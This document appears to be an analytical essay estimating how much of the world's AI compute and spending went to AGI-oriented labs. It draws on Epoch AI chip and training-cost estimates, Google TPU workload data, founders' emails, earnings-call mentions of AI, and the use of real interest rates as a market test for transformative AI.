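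At the new figure, AlphaGo Zero looks like an ordinary large run for 2017. A Google image model used slightly more computation that year, and Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, used slightly less. The start of the new class also looks less abrupt, because AlphaGo Fan used only about a quarter more computation than SNM-skip, a language model Google had published ten months earlier.

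Google also did very large training runs outside DeepMind, including GNMT and a 2016 Google Brain project that used more computation than AlphaGo Lee. The sudden break in 2015 seems to come mainly from the AlphaGo systems, and it largely disappears with the current estimates. This weakens any argument that an AGI-oriented lab was the first to train AI systems at a new scale.

If the old figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, DeepMind held the record from October 2017 until GPT-3. The core labs then held it for 71% of the time since AlphaGo Fan, compared with 49% under the revised figure.

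### What the largest runs cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 45 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest training runs when it came out. The cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017, cost about $600,000. Gemini Ultra cost about $30 million and GPT-4 about $40 million. If growth continued at that rate, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

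These figures cover electricity and the value that the hardware loses during the run. Other definitions of cost give very different results for GPT-4:

- Hardware and electricity for the final run: $40 million
- Hardware for the whole project, including experiments: $90 million
- Buying the hardware outright: $800 million

Cottier and colleagues also multiplied chip-hours by the chips' public rental price, which gave costs about twice as high on average. They expect this to overstate costs for large developers, which own their chips or negotiate a private price. Even their preferred method could be wrong by a factor of three to four for a single model, or five for models trained on Google's own chips. The growth rate is more reliable because the rental method gives a similar one, 2.6-fold a year.

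Gemini Ultra used more than twice as many operations as GPT-4 but cost less, partly because Google avoids Nvidia's profit margin by using its own chips. Google DeepMind would therefore rank first by operations, but OpenAI would rank first by cost.

### How much research computing goes into final runs

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimate, but only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, training data generated by other models, and models it never released.

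The $5 billion comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. Final runs accounted for 8% of a $6 billion total if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, or 12% of a $4 billion total if it did not spread the cost.

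GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the money spent on final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so a list of models published by the end of 2024 omits it, even though it was probably OpenAI's most expensive training run of 2024.

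In 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for the final training run is about 10% of that total. The share would be nearly 20% if the run cost twice as much, as the rental method suggests.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. The table's dollar amounts for final runs were calculated from the other figures.

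| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

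Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on all R&D computing, so comparing only final runs would understate OpenAI's lead by more than half.

Cottier and colleagues assumed a smaller gap, in which developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final training run. Their multiplier covers the work on a single model, while OpenAI's $5 billion also includes research that led to no release. Including that research gives a better measure of a lab's total spending, because the lab pays for failed ideas too.

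### The missing product models

Epoch AI's database includes YouTube's recommender systems from 2010 and 2016 and Netflix's from 2015, but gives no training computation for any of them. It lists 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations for DLRM-2020, a recommender model that Facebook published, which is about 2,000 times fewer than for Facebook's record-setting image model of 2018. But DLRM-2020 is a research model, and may be much smaller than the systems that choose what Facebook's users see.

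Such gaps follow from how Epoch AI builds the database. Epoch AI usually includes a model for a highly cited paper, a record test result, historical importance or wide use, and its *Data on AI Models* explains that coverage is limited to what developers make public. A company has little reason to publish details of a system that ranks its advertisements. Epoch AI also notes that some commercial image and video generators may be near the largest models in scale, but their developers have typically not published training details.

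AGI-oriented labs also keep some details of their models secret. The database has no computation figures for Anthropic's first Claude model or OpenAI's o1. But Epoch AI can often estimate a language model's computation from its scores on public tests, and no comparable tests exist for the system behind a social media feed.

The database has 12 models from 2024 that used at least 10²⁵ operations each, for a total of about 2.9 × 10²⁶. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for 34% of that total, or 44% with xAI. All 12 are large language models, though, so under the technical rule the AGI-oriented share is 100%.

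That cannot be right for spending, because most of Meta's capital spending that year went to its core business, even though its only entries above 10²⁴ operations were Llama models and a video generator.

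## How fleets of AI chips were used

At the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI labs and xAI used roughly 30% of the AI computing capacity running worldwide. The three labs on the core list (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) used about 20%. Both figures are ratios of Epoch AI estimates, and they depend partly on guesses about how Google and Meta allocate their chips.

Counts of chips include the machines that run recommender systems, serve users and carry out experiments, which lists of training runs leave out. But Epoch AI's estimates of chip counts for individual developers start in December 2023. For earlier years, some of the best evidence comes from Google's engineers, who have reported what their chips were running.

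### Google's chips from 2016 to 2022

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and does more than 90% of its training on them. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) breaks down Google's use of TPUs by type of neural network at four dates. "Serving" in the table means inference.

| Type of network | July 2016, serving | April 2019, training and serving | February 2020, serving | October 2022, training |
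|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders and simple networks | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | none listed | 21% | 28% | 57% |
| Transformer: BERT | none listed | not separated | 28% | 26% |
| Transformer: large language models | none listed | not separated | none listed | 31% |

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time, which suits speech and translation. Convolutional networks mostly handle images. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, is far smaller than GPT-3 and analyses text instead of writing it.

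In 2016, recommenders and recurrent networks used 90% of the chips. The recommender share is slightly too high because its row in the table also includes other simple networks. By April 2019, the four types of network had nearly equal shares. Less than a year later, all the Transformers Google was serving on these chips were BERT models. Large language models first appear in October 2022, almost two and a half years after GPT-3, when they accounted for 31% of the training on TPU v4, the newest Google chip in the table.

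Two of the four columns cover serving, one covers training and one covers both, so they do not form a single trend. Only the two serving columns, July 2016 and February 2020, are directly comparable. Between those dates the recommenders' share of serving fell from 61% to 25%. The amount of computing they used still grew if Google's capacity for serving models rose more than 2.4-fold, which is likely over three and a half years of rapid expansion.

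Recommenders still made up a quarter of Google's machine learning workload in 2022, according to Jouppi and colleagues, who list their uses as advertising, search ranking, YouTube and the Google Play app store. Google trains its advertising models on more than a trillion examples, and the models handle well over 100,000 requests a second.

These models are also one reason lists of training runs are a poor guide to spending. A recommender turns each word, video or user into a row of numbers by looking it up in a table, and one model's tables can fill several terabytes of memory. The chips therefore spend much of their time fetching data instead of multiplying numbers. A recommender can occupy many chips for a long time and still perform relatively few operations.

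#### What the Google figures leave out

Jouppi and colleagues call the work in their table "production workloads", which usually means computing for live services. If they meant the term strictly, the table would leave out research experiments, including much of DeepMind's work. But Google had not yet released a chatbot in October 2022, so much of the 31% was probably for models still in development.

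The figures leave out several other things:

- The October 2022 column covers one month of training on TPU v4. It excludes serving and any training on older TPUs.
- Up to a tenth of Google's training ran on other hardware, such as Nvidia's chips.
- In three of the four columns, 5% to 7% of the use falls outside the listed types.
- The table groups work by type of network and not by purpose, so a large language model built to improve search counts the same as one built as a step towards AGI.

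Leaving out serving could change the result a lot. If Google used as many chips for serving as for training in October 2022, and almost none of the serving was for large language models, those models would have used only about 15% of the chips. That would be Google's AGI-oriented share under the technical rule. The stated-aim rule would count only DeepMind's work, which the table doesn't list separately.

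Google's use of its chips kept changing after 2022. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) studied the TPUs that Google keeps for internal work and found that, within a single year, requests for the largest groups of chips grew as a share of all jobs. They link this to the spread of large models, though job size only roughly indicates what the chips were computing.

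### How Epoch AI estimates a lab's computing

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the computing capacity available to five developers from the end of 2023. Labs rarely publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI works from their electricity capacity, cloud bills or known data centres. It runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input from its own range, and publishes the median result with a range that contains 90% of the results.

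#### OpenAI

For OpenAI, the starting point is the total power of the data centres it uses, which the company has published. Epoch AI converts power into chips using the electricity that each type of server needs. An H100, with its share of the server and nearby equipment, needs about 1,453 watts. A simplified version of the calculation for 2024 is:

1. Power added during the year: 600 megawatts − 200 megawatts = 400 megawatts
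2. Chips, if all of them were H100s: 400 million watts ÷ 1,453 watts ≈ 275,000

The full model gives almost the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, an increase of 283,000. (The documentation has 384,000 for the later date.)

The 2023 figure depends more on the mix of chips. OpenAI was then using many A100s, Nvidia's previous model, each of which counts as about 0.32 H100e. With 200 megawatts, OpenAI could have run about 68,000 H100e using only A100s, or 138,000 using only H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI bought computing in the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, which puts the estimate roughly halfway between the two.

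Rounding adds uncertainty, since a published figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Epoch AI also puts a 10% chance on OpenAI's figures including power for cooling and other building systems, in which case they would correspond to fewer chips.

#### Anthropic and xAI

For Anthropic in 2024, Epoch AI started from the company's cloud bill. For 2025 it relied mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because this figure is a competitor's estimate, Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

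The spending and power figures don't match well. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, but the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's own chips. About half of its capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2, which delivers less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. But raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million.

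xAI is the easiest to estimate because it owns most of its machines and has announced their numbers. Its first data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, had 100,000 chips running by September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that a second batch of the same size was running by February 2025. Assuming that about two-thirds of the second batch was ready by the end of December, and adding some rented chips, xAI had about 203,000 H100e.

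#### The five estimates

The Meta figures cover the company's research and large-model teams, which became Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Ranges are in brackets.

| Developer | Main evidence | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published power capacity | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and an assumed share | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
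| Anthropic | Cloud bill for 2024, power for 2025 | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
| Meta's AI labs | Meta's chips and an assumed share | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| xAI | Known data centres | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |
| Sum of the middle estimates | | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 |

Google DeepMind has the highest middle estimate for 2024 and OpenAI has the highest for 2025, but their ranges overlap in both years, so the order of the labs is less certain than it looks in the table.

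"Use" here means that a lab had the chips available. Epoch AI does not estimate how much of the time they were running, and chips can sit idle even in a well-run fleet. Wongpanich and colleagues explain that a large training job can't start until every chip it needs is free, and that operators may leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. A lab with many idle chips would have a larger share of capacity than of the computing actually done.

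### The share of world computing

Epoch AI estimates quarterly AI chip sales by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, including chips that Google and Amazon acquired for themselves. Its middle estimates add up to 1.57 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2023 and 6.88 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI has no published total for the chips running worldwide at the end of 2024.

$386,000 ÷ 6,880,000 ≈ 5.6%$

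OpenAI therefore had 5.6% of all the computing power in the table at the end of 2024. The same calculation gives 6.6% for the end of 2023, but OpenAI's share probably did not fall, since the table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Nvidia's and Google's chips alone total 5.62 million H100e at the end of 2024, which puts OpenAI's share at 6.9%, close to the 2023 figure.

The 2023 total is also too low, because it leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and most of the TPUs that Google installed before 2023. Epoch AI considers the missing manufacturers minor and estimates that they made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. The shares for the end of 2024 are more reliable, because older chips were a small part of the total by then.

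#### The delay between sale and use

Dividing by chips sold understates the labs' share, because a chip can take months to go into service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when the maker delivers them, and the first buyer may be a company that assembles servers. The chips must then be installed, which the cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 took about three months, though it had reduced this to weeks by the end of the year.

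When sales are growing fast, even a short delay between selling chips and putting them to use greatly reduces the share of computing power that is running. More than a quarter of all the computing power sold by the end of 2024 was sold in the last three months of that year. If every chip went into use three months after it was sold, none of those chips was running on 31 December, and the total in use was 4.98 million H100e. With a six-month delay, it was 3.62 million.

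Epoch AI gives rounded totals for the end of 2025 of 20 million H100e sold, 16 million running assuming a three-month delay, and 12 million running assuming a six-month delay. The table divides the five labs' combined capacity by each total.

| Assumed delay | World total, end of 2024 | Five labs' share | World total, end of 2025 | Five labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88 million | 21% | 20 million | 31% |
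| Three months | 4.98 million | 29% | 16 million | 38% |
| Six months | 3.62 million | 41% | 12 million | 51% |

Changing only the assumed installation delay moves the 2025 share from under a third to about a half. But these calculations exaggerate the delay's effect, because Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta already exclude chips awaiting installation, based on a typical delay of about three months. A longer delay would reduce both the world total and the number of chips available to Google DeepMind and Meta's labs.

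Applying the same delay to both the numerator and the denominator narrows the range for the five labs' share. With no delay, Google DeepMind and Meta's labs would together have had about 970,000 H100e at the end of 2024. With a six-month delay, they would have had about 480,000, based on the low end of Epoch AI's figures for the share of each company's chips in service. The five labs' share is then 26% with no delay and 35% with a six-month delay. For the end of 2025, the range is 36% to 47%.

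A three-month delay is the most reasonable choice for 2024, because it matches the assumption behind the Google and Meta estimates. The shares at the end of that year are then:

- OpenAI: 386,000 ÷ 4.98 million ≈ 8%
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: 1,015,000 ÷ 4.98 million ≈ 20%
- All five labs: 1,466,000 ÷ 4.98 million ≈ 29%

By the end of 2025, the core three labs had 28% of the world's AI computing, and all five had 38%. Applying these figures to the period up to 2024 would therefore overstate the share these labs used.

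### How Google and Meta divide their chips

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's labs are the weakest, and these labs account for 46% of the five labs' combined capacity at the end of 2024. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that each of these labs used roughly half of its parent company's computing. The September 2026 estimates use slightly lower shares for 2024, with wide ranges.

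#### Google

Google said that about half of its machine learning computing in 2025 went to Google Cloud, which rents machines to outside customers but also serves Google DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. The other half went to Google's internal work. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

Only the split between cloud and internal work comes from Google. The 35% reflects Epoch AI's view that Gemini had fewer business users than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. One reason for the 57% is that Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on the accounting line that includes its shared AI research, nearly as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on R&D.

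SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that Google DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of all Google's computing. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement. If half of the computing went to the cloud business and 40% to Google DeepMind's training, only 10% was left for Google's consumer chatbot, search, advertising, YouTube and everything else. Google, whose advertising revenue is close to Meta's, probably needed more than that for its recommenders.

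Google gave no similar breakdown for 2024. Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's share of Google's computing by extending its 2025 result backwards with a wider range, 25% to 75%, and called this "a fairly unprincipled guess". The middle value of about 44% gives Google DeepMind 420,000 of the roughly 960,000 H100e that Google had running. Raising the share from 25% to 75% changes the five labs' share of world computing from 26% to 35%, the same as changing the delay from zero to six months.

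Google's own figures from 2022 make a share in the middle of that range plausible. Large language models took 31% of training on its newest chips before the company offered a chatbot, and recommendation models took 24%. Neither figure includes serving models to users, so they don't narrow the range much.

#### Meta

The evidence for Meta begins with its statement that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business. That does not mean that recommenders used most of its AI chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Meta's capital spending goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business:

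1. The 30% that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business.
2. That leaves 51% − 30% = 21% of capital spending for recommenders and other AI in the core business.
3. As a share of AI spending, this is 21% ÷ 70% = 30%.

Generative AI would then receive 70% of Meta's AI spending, even though most of the company's total spending went to the core business.

Other evidence about Meta is mixed. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train large models. That was about 18% of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates Meta had running, which was equivalent to 562,000 H100s, so the share used by its AI labs was probably not very low. In mid-2025, industry commentators guessed on a podcast that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the capacity Meta added in 2025 to its AI labs, but only a small part of what it added in 2024.

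Epoch AI estimated that Meta's labs used about 45% of its chips at the end of 2024, with a range of 25% to 80%. Based on the SemiAnalysis figures, this may be too high, but the five labs' share of world computing depends much less on Meta than on Google. If Meta's labs used only 20% of its chips, that share would fall from 29% to 27%.

#### Where research ends and products begin

Even with complete records from Google and Meta, it might be unclear which uses to count. Epoch AI tries to include large-model work and basic research and to exclude "core business" uses such as advertising, but warns that the distinction is not clear-cut. Google DeepMind may do research that improves Google's advertising, and Google and Meta may each use the same methods in their recommenders and chatbots.

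The AI summaries above Google's search results are hard to classify. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models that write them, so Epoch AI counts the computing as Google DeepMind's. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the summaries, along with recommenders, among the products that technology companies improve with AI. Under the stated-aim rule, the computing belongs to an AGI-oriented lab, although its immediate purpose is to answer search queries.

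### Models served through Microsoft's cloud

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that including the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, or 50% at most. By September, it treated 25% as the high estimate.

Adding 25% gives OpenAI about 483,000 H100e at the end of 2024. This raises its share of the computing in use from 8% to 10%, and the share of all five labs from 29% to 31%. Adding 50% raises the five labs' share to only 33%, so this choice affects the result less than the assumptions about Google do.

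This computing should count toward a measure of how much computing the labs' models used, because Microsoft's customers wanted OpenAI's models and OpenAI shared in the revenue. But Microsoft controlled and paid for the machines, and OpenAI could not move them to research, so a measure of what OpenAI spent on its own work should exclude them.

For a fair comparison, if computing that runs a lab's models on other companies' cloud services is excluded, it should be excluded for Anthropic too. Epoch AI estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing in 2025, so excluding it would have little effect on the five labs' combined share.

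### Owning chips and using them

Records of who owns AI chips differ greatly from estimates of who uses them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their machines, so their shares based on ownership would be close to zero. xAI would have the largest share of the three, even though it used less computing than OpenAI.

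At the end of 2024, Google and Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100 chips, or 32% of all the computing power sold by then. Their AI labs used the equivalent of about 670,000. Some of the rest had yet to be installed, and the others ran recommenders and other products or, in Google's case, served cloud customers. Counting all of the two companies' chips as AGI-oriented would give a total more than three times what their labs used.

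Microsoft's purchases show how one company's chips can serve both AGI-oriented labs and applied machine learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Omdia, a market research firm, that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100 and similar chips in 2024. OpenAI's capacity grew by the equivalent of 283,000 H100s that year. Even if all of that growth had come from Microsoft's new chips, about 200,000 would have been left for Microsoft's own products and its other customers.

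Large technology companies use their AI chips in three main ways: renting them out, supplying their own AI labs, and running or improving products. Epoch AI finds it "quite unclear" which of these takes the most computing, so a list of Nvidia's biggest customers is poor evidence of how much computing went to AGI-oriented work.

### The other 70%

At the end of 2024, about 3.5 million of the 4.98 million H100 equivalents in use were outside the five labs. Epoch AI says they were probably used by smaller developers of language models, by companies running freely available models, and for systems that work on images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendations. It has not estimated how much computing power went to each.

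Some of these users also aim to build AGI, so the 70% is not a measure of applied machine learning. The five labs are all American or American-owned, so they include no Chinese developers. Huawei's AI chips and the versions of Nvidia's chips designed for China total about 480,000 H100e in Epoch AI's sales table, or 7% of all sales by the end of 2024. That excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese companies also run large recommender systems, so only part of this computing could have gone to AGI-oriented work.

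The labs' 29% includes a lot of inference for ordinary customers. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, research took about $5 billion of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing. If the other four labs had divided their chips in that same proportion, research and training at all five would have used about 21% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2024.

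## What the spenders said they were paying for

The early backers of DeepMind and OpenAI often gave AGI as their reason for funding them, either because they wanted it or because they feared what others would do with it. Public companies mostly told their shareholders about products and productivity. Bond prices suggest that investors as a whole did not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

### The first backers

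DeepMind's first major investor was among the people who already took AGI seriously. In 2010 DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, and used the occasion to meet Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who supported the institute behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that AGI would probably kill everyone, had co-founded the institute. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, then invested in DeepMind.

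Elon Musk also put money into DeepMind. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might be dangerous, and not to make a return. By then Google had bought the company and Musk was becoming known for such warnings, so this explanation was convenient for him.

Google's motives for buying DeepMind in 2014 are less clear. Press reports at the time said that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but that is evidence of what the sellers believed. Google was already buying deep learning expertise, so the purchase doesn't necessarily mean that its managers expected AGI.

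On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable discussion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman helped found OpenAI, so he knew firsthand what had influenced that decision. He had no such role at DeepMind, although the meeting with Thiel fits what he wrote. He also had something to gain from crediting Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI, because it made Yudkowsky's opposition look self-defeating. Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, and Smoking Robot presents the post as a retort to him.

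Better evidence about OpenAI comes from messages its founders wrote at the time. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. His argument combines belief in AGI with fear of a rival. The email became public because Musk later sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit's mission. The founders did not write these messages for a court, but each side in a lawsuit chooses which ones to emphasise. It helps Musk's case to show that he gave money for a charitable purpose, and OpenAI's to show that he wanted control.

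The reasons of OpenAI's founding donors varied. Besides Musk, Thiel and other individuals, the donors included Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers, and Infosys, an Indian IT company. Both companies had commercial reasons to support AI research.

A later email from the same lawsuit shows commercial rivalry more clearly. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Altman telling OpenAI's board in October 2022 that one of the company's strategies would discourage others from releasing equally powerful models. Altman added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

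### Microsoft's mixed motives

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, both to catch up with competitors and to pursue AGI. That June Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead and thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott was arguing for a deal, so he had reason to stress the threat, but he was writing privately to people who could check his claims. In July the companies announced the investment as a step towards AGI.

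The people who pay for computers and the people who use them can have different aims. According to an account by the journalist Karen Hao, quoted by the blogger henryaj in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to use all of the chips for one new language model because he saw larger language models as the fastest route to AGI. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. On this evidence, worry about Google was part of the reason Microsoft paid for the machine, while a belief about AGI helped determine how OpenAI used it.

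Such beliefs may also have mattered less as the results came in. henryaj argues that a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars became less risky once researchers had found scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing. An investor could then pay for a better product without any view on AGI. By January 2023 the fear of falling behind had spread to others. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described large technology companies and business leaders as deeply worried about generative AI.

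### What public companies told shareholders

Managers of listed companies discuss their results with investors on quarterly earnings calls, and data companies search the transcripts for particular words. Butters (2023), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q2 Earnings Calls*, found the term "AI" on the calls of 177 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. FactSet, the data company he works for, counted 199 for the first quarter of 2024. Butters (2025) counted 241 for the last quarter of 2024, and Butters (2026) counted 337, about two-thirds of the index, for the first quarter of 2026.

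None of these counts covers "AGI", and counting uses of "AI" does not show what speakers meant by it. The 199 companies mentioned AI a median of five times on their calls for early 2024. Meta had the most mentions, with 95, followed by Nvidia with 86 and Microsoft with 74. Some of Meta's mentions may have concerned its new goal of general intelligence and others its advertising, but the count does not separate them.

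A count of mentions of "AGI" would be hard to interpret too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved, but Kahn's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (2026) reported that nobody could agree on what the term meant. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) notes that AGI now appears in the labs' marketing as well as their research plans. More mentions could therefore mean that more managers believed in AGI, or only that the word had become fashionable. Corporate vocabulary changes quickly, and Axios' *AI terms skyrocket in company earnings calls* (2025) reports that mentions of "agentic AI", "digital labor" and similar terms rose 779% in a year.

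One series covers the whole period from 2012. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* scores how much, and how favourably, each listed US company talks about AI on its calls. A company counts as "AI positive" in a quarter if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for all years. The share of AI-positive companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% in the third quarter of 2025.

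Yet by McKinsey's estimate, large technology companies were already spending heavily on AI in 2016, when few companies said much about it to investors. Both can be true because a few very large companies did most of the spending, while the Fed's measure gives every company the same weight.

When executives explain what AI is for, they tend to promise future productivity gains. In the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), about 95% of earnings-call sentences that mention both AI and productivity concern future gains. The spending therefore rests on expectations, mostly of cheaper or better work.

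Public companies are more cautious in their annual reports, because US securities law requires them to describe their business and its risks there. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) tracks the AI risks that companies disclose in these reports. A warning about AI risk may concern a lawsuit or a competitor, so the number of warnings doesn't measure belief in AGI.

Silence about AGI is also weak evidence of what a company was paying for. A manager who privately expects AGI still has good reason to talk to shareholders about next year's advertising revenue, while a start-up founder looking for backers who want AGI has an incentive to emphasize it.

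### What interest rates should show

Prices offer a way around these incentives, since investors lose money if they act on beliefs they don't hold. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if markets expected transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

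Their reasoning is about saving. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people save, borrowers must pay more to attract their money. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%.

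Share prices are a worse guide, because good and bad news about AI could each move them either way. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated how much different forecasts should raise the real interest rate on 30-year loans. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI, if it came, would cause extinction.

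| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 percentage points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 percentage points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 percentage points |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero that March. Investors were clearly not pricing in a 50% chance within ten years. They could still have been giving AI a 10% chance by 2043, because an effect of half a percentage point is easy to miss. The real rate rose two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

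Rates have since risen further. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range.

#### Objections to the test

AGI could arrive without bringing 30% growth. Someone could expect AI to do most intellectual work and still think that laws, factories and shortages would limit growth to 5% a year. Halperin himself says that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. The test therefore concerns a more extreme event than the arrival of AGI.

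*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth can mean new goods as well as more of the same ones. If future money will buy things that don't exist today, such as a cure for ageing, people may save more even though they expect to be rich.

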